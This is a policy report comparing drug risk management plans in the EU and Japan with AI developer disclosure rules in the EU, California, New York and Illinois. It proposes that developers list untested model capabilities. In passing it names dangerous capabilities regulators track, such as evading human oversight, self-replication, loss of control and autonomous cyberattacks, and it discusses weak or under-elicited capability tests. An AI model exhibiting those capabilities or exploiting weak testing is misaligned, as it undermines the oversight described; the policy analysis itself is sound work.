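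It is hard to guess whether companies now resolve a larger share. Suppose a drug had ten uncertainties under the old rules and researchers answered two of them in five years. If the new rules had kept five of the unanswered ones off the list, the share would have been 40% instead of 20%, although researchers had learned the same amount. A useful new study would also have to record why each uncertainty was removed, as Vermeer and his colleagues did for the biologicals.

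Outsiders will be able to count how many listed gaps are answered for recent medicines, because EMA now publishes the plans and their updates. The first five-year count will be possible from late 2028.

### Eight years of Japanese plans

Japan has required risk management plans since April 2013, with the same three classes of concern as the EU. Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka (2025), in *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns*, compared the first plans of 38 drugs approved in fiscal year 2014 with the plans in force eight years later. They had to get the old versions from a private company because the website of Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), shows only the latest.

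The Japanese lists changed even less than the European ones, despite the longer follow-up:

| What happened to the entry | 17 biologicals, EU (about 5 years) | 38 drugs, Japan (8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential risks at approval | 99 | 119 |
| Moved to another class | 20 | 14 |
| Dropped | 9 | 0 |
| Unchanged | 70 | 105 |
| Missing information at approval | 103 | 59 |
| Moved to another class | 3 | 0 |
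| Dropped | 8 | 7 |
| Unchanged | 92 | 52 |
| New entries of any class | 59 | 52 |

Over eight years, companies confirmed 14 (12%) of the potential risks in the Japanese plans, reclassifying them as identified risks, and dismissed none. They also kept all 155 identified risks from the first plans.

The seven items of missing information that companies removed may not all have been answered. Japan does not normally publish the reasons for changes to a plan, so Ishiguro and colleagues looked for them in PMDA's reviews of later applications, such as those for new uses of a drug. Where they found no trial evidence there, they attributed the change to safety monitoring, as they did for all seven removals. These attributions therefore give little information about what the monitoring found.

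Almost half of the 59 items concerned patients with liver disease, kidney disease or other illnesses. Some of these would probably not qualify for a list under the EU's 2017 definition.

The study left out drugs whose plans ended early because the company stopped selling the drug or lost its approval. The count would therefore miss any suspected harm that proved serious enough to take a drug off the market. This omission probably doesn't explain why companies dismissed none of the 119 suspicions, since a drug that proves safer than feared normally stays on sale.

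Most of the harms that companies confirmed after approval had not been on the first lists, even as suspicions. Companies upgraded 14 entries to identified risks and added 29 new ones, so about a third of the 43 had been on the first lists. Among the European biologicals, companies added 21 new identified risks and upgraded at most 20 potential risks, so the share there was about half or less. Some of the new harms may have come from new uses of a drug. Even so, companies seem to find at least as many harms through general surveillance as they correctly predict in their lists of suspicions.

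### Two explanations for the Japanese result

Ishiguro and colleagues suggest two reasons why some potential risks stayed on the lists. One is that the planned studies could not establish whether the drug caused the harm. About 80% of the additional safety activities in Japan are studies that collect new data on patients taking the drug, without a control group.

Suppose a company follows 3,000 people on the invented migraine tablet for a year and 12 of them have a heart attack, a rate of 4 in 1,000. If similar people who do not take the tablet have heart attacks at the same rate, the data give no sign that the tablet raises the risk. If their rate is 2 in 1,000, the tablet may have doubled the risk. Without a control group, the company has to take the comparison rate from other data, about people who may have been healthier or sicker than its own patients.

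A study without controls can still confirm some harms, such as a severe allergic reaction minutes after an injection. It is much worse at showing that a drug doesn't cause a common illness. This would be consistent with companies confirming a few suspected risks and ruling out none. Ishiguro and colleagues recommend using Japan's growing health databases, which would allow comparisons with untreated patients.

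The other explanation is that the studies found no sign of a causal link, but the entries stayed because Japan's guideline defines which risks to list but has no criteria for removing them. Many of the 38 drugs had reached the end of the period in which the company must complete its safety studies, and most of their potential risks were still listed.

The study's data cannot separate these explanations, because they show only whether an entry stayed. For the European biologicals, companies dropped nine of 99 potential risks before Revision 2 had set out any grounds for removal. A regulator and a company can evidently agree to drop a risk without written criteria, so the lack of criteria is probably not the whole explanation in Japan. But criteria matter too, since Esslinger and colleagues found that Janssen's EU lists shrank sharply once Revision 2 applied.

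If the studies are too weak, Japan needs better ones, and a new rule for removing entries would only hide the lack of answers. If the answers exist and the entries are out of date, such a rule would make the lists more useful with little work.

### When a plan ends with questions open

In Japan the whole plan can end. Regulators re-examine each new drug, normally eight years after approval, or ten for a rare-disease drug, and decide whether the company still needs a plan. The conditions for ending it include that the missing information has been collected, no new safety concerns have been found and the existing risks have not changed significantly.

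A suspected risk that nobody has studied well easily meets the last of these conditions. For example, if there is no good evidence about whether a drug causes cancer, there will be no significant change to report.

Between April 2013 and March 2023, 72 drugs with risk management plans completed re-examination, and regulators ended the plans for 69 of them, according to *Current situation and issues regarding termination of risk management plans in Japan*. The last versions of those 69 plans still listed 164 potential risks and 92 items of missing information. The researchers checked whether doctors could find these entries in the package insert, Japan's official product information.

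The original paper reported that 16 of the 69 drugs had potential risks that were not in the insert. In June 2026, *Correction* (Kameyama, Hosaka and Maeda, 2026) revised this to 15 drugs (21.7%), and the number of such risks from 24 to 23 (14.0% of the 164). The correction makes little difference to the argument. It did not change the finding that 16 of the 92 items of missing information, across 11 drugs, were not in the insert.

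The absent entries were often about harms that take years to appear. Nine of the 23 potential risks concerned cancer, and seven of those nine were for diabetes drugs. All seven items of missing information about effects on cardiovascular risk concerned diabetes drugs, and none appeared in the inserts. For two of the seven, the re-examination report said that the entry should be deleted. For the other five, it gave no such instruction and stated, for example, that there were no new safety concerns or that routine monitoring would continue.

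Ending the plans interrupted little research, since only two of the 69 drugs still had an additional study under way. One was a trial with a single remaining patient in Japan, and the other was a survey that had enrolled 1,461 patients against a target of 1,000. The greater loss is oversight, because the company no longer has to submit periodic safety reports and PMDA takes the plan off its website. Routine collection of suspected reactions continues, but each company decides how closely to follow the questions in the old plan.

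The end of a plan can also affect measures that protect patients. For 43 of the 69 drugs, the company was still taking additional steps to reduce risk, mostly giving leaflets and other materials to patients or doctors. In an earlier survey of companies, three said they had stopped such work when a plan ended, and six said they had continued it. Several found the decision difficult because the government had given no clear guidance.

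### Potential risks missing from the package insert

In *Important potential risks not reflected in Japanese drug labeling*, Kameyama, Ide and Maeda (2026) examined 330 Japanese plans that were active in May 2023. The plans listed 772 potential risks, of which 134 (17.4%) were not in the package insert. These entries could also disappear from view once the plans end.

The researchers relied on what each plan stated about the insert, then tested this method by reading the inserts for 60 randomly chosen risks. The two methods gave different results for one risk. After adjusting for such errors, the researchers estimated the true share at 18.4%. A more serious weakness is that they excluded 307 of the 637 plans available in May 2023, because companies had revised them or PMDA had removed them before the analysis a year later. Those plans may have differed from the unchanged ones.

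About 28% of the potential cancer risks and 33% of the potential infection risks were absent from the inserts, compared with 2% of those affecting blood vessels. Companies' reasons included uncertainty about whether the harm would occur and a lack of cases in Japan. Cancers develop slowly, and a patient who catches an infection may have caught it without the drug, so doctors have few clear cases of either to report.

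Kameyama and colleagues do not recommend solving this by putting every potential risk in the insert, because an insert full of weakly supported suspicions would make it harder for doctors to find the warnings they need. They would prefer regulators to continue a plan for as long as it contains unresolved risks, and they cite the EU as a model because EU plans last for the life of the product. They are too generous to the EU, since a company can remove an unresolved entry from an EU plan while the plan continues.

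Kameyama and colleagues also write that potential risks "are often later confirmed as serious adverse reactions". In the 38-drug cohort, companies confirmed 14 of 119 potential risks in eight years, and most of the rest remained neither proven nor refuted. The 14 confirmations are enough to justify keeping the open questions visible.

In January 2025 a Japanese government subcommittee criticised the practice of ending safety measures for all drugs once re-examination is complete. The duty to have a plan came from a condition attached to each drug's approval, so it lapsed when regulators lifted the condition. The subcommittee proposed making the plan a direct legal obligation, and in May 2025 Japan revised its main law on medicines and medical devices accordingly. The revision could let regulators keep a plan in force after re-examination or revive it when a new concern arises. But Japan has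 not yet specified what should happen to a plan that reaches re-examination with questions still unanswered.

### Whether the lists protect patients

None of these studies compares patient harm with and without a list of safety concerns. They count entries, so an answer about liver failure counts the same as one about a harm that turned out to be trivial. The Japanese research on package inserts concerns doctors' access to information and did not assess whether any patient came to harm.

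A direct comparison would be difficult because the EU and Japan each introduced plans for all new drugs at about the same time, which left no similar group of new drugs without them. Researchers also can't compare the 20.7% with results from before 2005 because, as Vermeer pointed out, nobody systematically recorded the uncertainties at approval until plans existed. They could compare how long regulators took to warn about a new harm before and after 2005. But the EU also rebuilt much of its safety monitoring in the following decade, so any improvement could have had other causes.

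The low resolution rate is also weak evidence that the lists fail. Vermeer noted, for example, that five years may be too short to study cancers. An entry still open in the fifth year is on time if the plan schedules the study's final report for the eighth. A fairer measure would count the answers that arrive by the promised date, though the result might still be disappointing, since required studies often finish late.

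Like studies of suspected harms, studies of whether companies' extra measures to reduce risk work are often late. *Duration of Effectiveness Evaluation of Additional Risk Minimisation Measures* (Essink, Zomerdijk and colleagues, 2023) examined these evaluations for medicines that the EU approved between 2012 and 2021. It estimated a 20.7% chance that an evaluation would be complete within five years of approval (confidence interval 6.8% to 32.6%). The match with Vermeer's figure is a coincidence. Of the individual studies, 81% were late.

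The answer to a listed question may not come from the study in the plan. Duijnhoven (2016), in *Assessing long-term and rare adverse effects of medicines*, examined potential cancer risks in the plans of 48 products. Eighteen products had such a risk listed, and companies had planned additional studies for 89% of these. More often than not, evidence about the cancer risk came from other sources before the planned studies produced any, and Duijnhoven judged the studies' added value to be modest. Listing the risk may still have helped regulators know what to look for in other people's research, but his results do not show how much they would have noticed without the listing.

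## What AI developers must disclose about what they did not test

None of the AI laws of the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to list the capabilities it has not tested. The three state laws require summaries of the risk assessments the developer has carried out. The EU's rules require more, including some of the assumptions behind the developer's conclusions, but a developer can still omit any mention of a capability that nobody tested.

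In this report, an unassessed capability is one that the developer has not tested or has tested too weakly to support a conclusion. Developers usually report their tests in a system card, which they publish with the model and which also covers its risks and safeguards.

### Which developers are covered, and since when

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely. The state laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties in these laws fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

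| Law | When it applies | Who oversees the developer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | The Attorney General; an emergency office reviews incident reports | $1 million per violation |
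| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | The emergency management agency, the Attorney General and a private auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

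The EU dates come from *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The EU fines come from Article 101 of the Act. The California date comes from *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and the Illinois dates from *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), both by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, reports the Illinois penalties.

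For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU maximum for the same company is about 15 times as high, and it rises with revenue.

### The EU's Model Report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Meta chose not to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

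A company that follows the Code identifies a model's systemic risks before release, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. It must always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company determines for itself whether there are other risks. The Code lists 14 capabilities for it to consider as possible sources of risk, such as evading human oversight, replicating itself and controlling physical systems, but the company doesn't have to account for each one.

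It then sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The report must include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, along with how staff ran and scored each test. Some of the other required explanations could expose a gap:

| What the company has to explain | A gap this could reveal (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold | The case assumes that the model cannot work unsupervised for days |
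| Uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products | Nobody has tested the model inside software that controls laboratory equipment |
| The limits of its safeguards | Staff tested a filter only in English |
| Why no independent outside evaluator took part, if none did | Only the company's own staff looked for dangerous biological knowledge |

The stated conditions come closest to an entry in a drug risk management plan, because the AI company has to update its report if one of them comes true. But it doesn't have to investigate whether that is likely, as a drug company would with a suspected harm.

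Outside evaluation is the only kind of testing that a company is explicitly asked to give reasons for skipping. A company can do without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it found nobody qualified despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. If it found nobody, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

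To use this second exemption, the company compares the new model with one that has gone through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also introduce no new risk scenario and have no known difference that could make it more dangerous. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests on a slightly smaller copy of a model. Makers of generics similarly take over the safety concerns listed for the original medicine, but an open question about an older AI model may never have been listed.

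Under the Code, a company also has a reason to be vague about gaps in its testing. It has promised to run state-of-the-art tests for every risk it identifies, so if it says it ran no tests for cyberattacks, it admits breaking that promise. Drug regulators, by contrast, expect companies to list missing information.

### When a test is too weak

Suppose a developer asks its model 40 times to break into a well-defended network, and the model fails every time. By the rule of three, this rules out only success rates above about 7.5%. If the true rate were 2%, the model would still fail all 40 attempts about 45% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

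The model might also have done better if the testers had put in more effort. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can involve better tools, more computing time or extra training. The Code requires companies to match the elicitation that attackers could achieve. Companies must also describe their elicitation in the Model Report, so the AI Office can judge whether 40 failures are good evidence that the model can't do the task.

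The company must also supply at least five random samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples can reveal mistakes, such as a software fault that stopped the model from working. If a fault spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would include at least one spoiled run about 41% of the time.

All this helps a regulator recognise a weak test, if someone at the AI Office has the time and expertise to read the report closely, but it doesn't help with tests the developer never ran.

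### Monitoring and updates after release

A company that follows the Code keeps gathering evidence after release about each systemic risk it has identified. It can collect user feedback, reward people who find flaws, and search known malware for signs that attackers have used the model. This is closer to routine pharmacovigilance than to a post-authorisation safety study, because it collects whatever evidence turns up.

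Independent evaluators have a larger role than they do for medicines. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, the company gives an adequate number of them free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules. It can delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days after learning of them, unless publication would, for example, materially increase the risk. These evaluators could test a capability the company overlooked, but the company doesn't have to tell them which capabilities it overlooked.

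The company updates the Model Report when it has reason to think that its safety case has weakened. It must finish the update before releasing a change that would weaken the case. For its most capable models, it also sends a new version at least every six months, except when the model's capabilities and behaviour are unchanged, the model is similarly safe, or a more capable model will replace it within a month. Each update comes with a record of what changed and why.

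The Code requires companies to declare missing information when they report serious incidents, such as a death or a major security breach. If a company doesn't yet know something the incident report should contain, such as the chain of events, it has to record that it doesn't know. The Code has no matching requirement for the Model Report, where a statement of what the company doesn't know about each of the 14 capabilities would provide much of a list of missing information.

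### Who reads the Model Report

The company sends the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the company sends an interim version straight away. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable. EMA's committees, by contrast, assess a medicine's plan before approval and can insist that the drug company add another entry.

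Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. The AI Office could use any of these powers to follow up on a gap it had noticed.

The company publishes a summary of its full report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Outside researchers would be well placed to notice what is missing, but they may never see the assumptions and uncertainties in the full report.

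### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow the framework.

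The law limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A developer could therefore leave out a model's ability to sway voters without breaking this law, whereas the EU Code includes manipulation as one of its four fixed risks.

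Within that definition, the developer largely decides which capabilities to test, because it writes the framework. If it commits in the framework to testing whether a model helps with biological weapons and then skips the test, the Attorney General can sue, because failing to follow one's own framework is a violation. Skipping a test that the developer never committed to doesn't violate the framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

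A reader can still find some gaps by comparing the framework with the transparency report, much as an assessor compares a drug's list of safety concerns with the trial protocol. A capability that appears only in the framework needs an explanation, but the comparison can't reveal a capability that both documents omit.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would probably violate this ban if it claimed to have tested a model "for all catastrophic risks" when it had not. It is much less clear whether silence about one untested capability could count as misleading.

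In California reports, developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A reader can therefore learn that a developer withheld a test result, but has no right to learn that it never ran a test. Developers must keep the full text for five years.

California's Office of Emergency Services reviews reports of critical safety incidents and receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. The law doesn't require the office to review the transparency reports. An employee responsible for safety who knows that the developer skipped a promised test can report this to the Attorney General, and the law forbids the developer from retaliating.

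New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a transparency report whose contents match California's nearly word for word. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers also file a "disclosure statement" with the new office, but it covers who owns the company and whom to contact, not testing.

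The main difference for untested capabilities is that New York's office can write rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. Without a new law, the office could arguably use this power to require developers to disclose which capabilities they did not test.

### Illinois and the audit

Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Its requirement for an independent audit sets it apart from the California and New York laws, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An early version of California's bill would have introduced annual audits in 2030, to give a new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. Earlier drafts of New York's bill also included a third-party audit, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law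 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, describes any failures and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends it to the state. It must keep the report for as long as the model exists, plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

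An auditor should notice if the developer skipped a test that its framework promised. This is a real improvement on California, where a skipped test might be revealed only by an employee or a lawsuit. But the auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. The auditor's duty does not clearly include asking which capabilities the framework should have covered, although a bold auditor might raise this in the recommendations.

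Wilson Sonsini points out that Illinois, unlike the other two states, also requires the risk summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable. If several developers publish their summaries in a comparable form, a researcher can write a program that flags every risk that three companies assessed and a fourth did not. The fourth company might have a good reason for the omission, but outsiders could ask about it.

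### OpenAI's suspicion about Astra

Developers sometimes disclose doubts when no law requires it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's own safety policy. The 2025 version of that policy reserved the level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

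In drug-plan terms, OpenAI declared an important potential risk in August and reclassified it as an identified risk 25 days later, which confirmed the risk but did not remove it. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, much as a regulator might narrow a medicine's approved use.

For the arthritis drug tofacitinib, the same step took more than eight years after American approval. It took longer mostly because a drug company has to wait for patients to have heart attacks, while an AI developer can test a capability directly, thousands of times if necessary. OpenAI could therefore answer its question before release, when the answer could still affect who got the model. But OpenAI established only that the model had a capability, and how much harm follows also depends on whether attackers can get past the safeguards.

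OpenAI also set the threshold, raised the suspicion and judged the evidence itself, whereas regulators ordered the tofacitinib trial and judged its results. We can't infer from one announced suspicion how often developers keep suspicions to themselves, or how often their models have capabilities that the developers never thought to suspect.

### Doubts in earlier system cards

Anthropic had similarly applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. In a drug plan, a potential risk likewise leads to extra work while it is still only suspected.

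Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (February 2026) contains an admission closer to missing information. The model did so well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer show whether it was below the next danger threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. This evidence is weak, since the respondents worked for the developer and were predicting rather than measuring. But readers of the card can see that weakness, which a bare statement that the model was below the threshold would have hidden.

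These admissions were useful, and each concerned a capability that the developer was already watching. But they were scattered through long documents, and each developer chose its own wording. To find out what three companies had left untested, a reader would have to go through hundreds of pages and notice what was missing.

### Grading the reports

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies on 100 indicators covering areas such as training data, risks and use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the addition of new companies, so it doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. The index also covers far more than safety tests, and a company could meet most of the indicators without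 having tested for a dangerous capability that none of them covers.

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched companies' public documents for passages that matched each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. This is a good way to find out whether a proposed duty has a precedent in the industry, but it measures completeness poorly because one relevant passage is enough for a match, however little testing lies behind it.

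For chemical and biological tests there is now a reporting standard, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It sets out what a developer should report about each test, including:

- which threat the test is meant to represent
- how the developer built and scored it
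- how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities
- how the model did compared with people
- how the results affected the developer's conclusions

The standard comes with a three-page template and worked examples. Following it would expose the weakness in the invented network test above, because readers would interpret the 40 failures differently if they knew how the testers ran the test.

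STREAM is a standard for reporting tests that took place, so a developer could follow it perfectly for five biological tests and leave readers unaware of a sixth that it never ran. The standard could still help with declaring gaps. If developers described their tests in the same way, outsiders could more easily agree on which ones were too weak to count. California's law encourages developers to follow industry best practice in their disclosures, so even a voluntary standard could gain some influence there.

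### The AI rules beside the drug plan

The EU Code is strongest on updates and on information for the regulator, and Illinois is strongest on outside checking. None of the AI rules requires developers to declare their gaps, so none assigns a study to a declared gap or sets a date for an answer.

| Element of the drug plan | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
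|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of suspected harms and gaps | Identified risks, with some uncertainties and assumptions; no list of untested capabilities | Summary of assessments done | Summary of assessments done | Summary of assessments done, in machine-readable form |
| Reasons for omission | For using no outside evaluator, or for treating a model as similarly safe | For redactions only | For redactions only | No duty to explain untested capabilities |
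| Study assigned to each gap | None; general monitoring of each identified risk | None | None | None |
| Due date for an answer | None | None | None | None |
| Outside reviewer | AI Office receives the full report; outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None assigned to the transparency report | None assigned to the transparency report | Yearly auditor from 2028, who checks compliance with the framework rules |
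| Update | When the safety case weakens, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New report for a new or substantially modified model | New report for a new or substantially modified model | Yearly review of the framework |

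## What a required list of unassessed AI capabilities would contain

Nobody appears to have proposed a law requiring AI developers to list the capabilities they have not assessed and investigate each one by a set date. Several proposals cover part of the idea. A newsletter article, *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, suggests that developers describing a model should tell prospective users which important questions remain untested. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions selective testing as a problem, and *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard record of the circumstances in which evaluators tested a model. All three concern documentation. Drug companies must also investigate the gaps they list, and the rules on medicines are still the closest precedent for that requirement.

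### Earlier proposals for drug-style regulation

People who compare AI models with medicines have mostly wanted a regulator to approve models before release. According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a regime like that of the FDA, the American drug regulator, at a US congressional hearing in 2023. *Safe before sale* (2023), a detailed early proposal from the Ada Lovelace Institute that drew on interviews with 20 experts, recommended requiring developers to prove their models safe before release and allowing regulators to demand new evidence afterwards. EU regulators use a similar power when they require a safety study of a marketed medicine.

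The same paper warned that the FDA mostly judges products for narrow uses, so its methods may miss the unexpected capabilities of a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organization, similarly thought that FDA methods suited finished applications better than the general models underneath them, because it is hard to list all the harms a general model might cause.

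Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, argue that drug-style approval works only if the regulator can define the product, identify the companies that make it, measure its harms and check whether those companies ran the required tests. In 2024 they found AI weak on all of these conditions but thought this could change. *Certified Safe* (2024) was more favourable and recommended steps to prepare for an approval system.

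Governments at first preferred disclosure, as in the EU and state rules described earlier. Pre-release approval returned to the debate in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said models should be released after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker and did not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

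*What Should Be Done*, a post in a former White House staffer's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, argued that month that the order had nonetheless created a licensing system in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI was reportedly limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission. If that was right, a published list of what they still had to test would also have helped developers.

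Some of the industry's leaders have since asked for formal rules:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the US government to be able to block models that fail mandatory tests, as it can with aircraft (Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body that the industry would fund and the government would back (TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*).
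- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called in October for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*).

Three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress by December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation system and would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. The debate is mostly about when the government may stop a model, but a regulator with that power could also, like EMA, let a product onto the market with known gaps in the information about it and require the company to fill them.

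### What belongs on the list

A developer would need a catalogue of capabilities. The 14 capabilities and four fixed risks in the EU's Code of Practice could be a first version. The developer would fill in a row for each one, stating what it tested, on which version of the model, with which tools, and whether the safeguards were on. It would mark some rows "not tested". This coverage table would have the same purpose as a drug company's tables of who took the medicine in its trials.

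The list of unassessed capabilities would be shorter than the table, because each entry leads to a study. Adapting EMA's test for missing information, a developer would list a capability if:

- people could plausibly use the model in that way
- there is a reason to suspect that the model has the capability
- the existing tests are too weak to settle the question.

The first condition has to be broader than it is for medicines, where only approved uses count. The developer would have to include foreseeable misuse, because a criminal will ignore an AI company's terms of use.

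Reasons for suspicion would come from much the same places as they do for drugs:

| Source of suspicion for a medicine | Counterpart for an AI model | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | A high score on a test that only approximates the real task | The model answers written questions about laboratory faults better than most biologists |
| Harm from a related medicine | The capability in an earlier or rival model | A rival with similar scores can find unknown software flaws |
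| Reports from doctors and patients | Reports from users and outside researchers | A customer's model copied itself to another server |
| The way the drug acts in the body | Training or tools that make the capability likely | The developer trained the model on thousands of negotiations |

The developer could decide whether a suspicion is important by asking whether confirming the capability in tests would change who gets the model or which safeguards it needs. This is a version of a question that EMA dropped from its 2016 draft.

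Requiring a reason to list a capability favours a company that never looks for problems, as it does with drugs. For the Code's four fixed risks, which include weapons and cyberattacks, the rule could be stricter and require an entry whenever the tests are weak. For other capabilities, the coverage table would still show which ones nobody had tested, and a reviewer could ask why.

An entry should also describe something a tester could observe, such as "completing a week-long software project without help", rather than "autonomy", which is too vague to test.

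### Studies, deadlines and reviewers

EU regulators sort required drug studies by how much the approval relies on them. An AI regulator could instead sort studies by when it needs the answer. If a capability could cause irreversible harm, the developer would have to test for it before release. For other entries, the developer could release the model with temporary safeguards and finish the study by a fixed date. If no useful study is feasible, the developer would monitor use of the model and explain why it can't do more.

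The dates could usually be months rather than years away, because developers don't have to wait for patients to fall ill. Before a study starts, the developer would state how many attempts the model gets, how hard testers will try to draw out the capability, and which result would settle the question. Without such a plan, the developer could stop testing as soon as the results looked reassuring.

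Missing a study deadline needs to have consequences. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 study commitments. Restricting an AI model when its study is late would be easier than withdrawing a medicine, since most customers could temporarily return to the previous model.

The reviewer must be able to add entries as well as check the ones the developer chose. The EU's AI Office is an obvious candidate for this role because it already receives developers' Model Reports. In the United States, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could do the job with outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire such auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department review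 developers regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, especially for weapons and cyberattacks. His bill would give that work to the National Security Agency.

### When an entry could come off

If the study shows that the model has the capability, the developer would record it as an identified risk and keep the necessary safeguards. If a strong enough test finds no sign of the capability, the developer would remove the entry from the list.

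A developer should not remove an entry from the list just because a newer model has been released or no incidents have been reported. If nobody can find a feasible way to test a capability, the developer could move its entry to a separate heading for open questions, so that readers don't think the capability has been assessed.

### A first entry: helping novices in the laboratory

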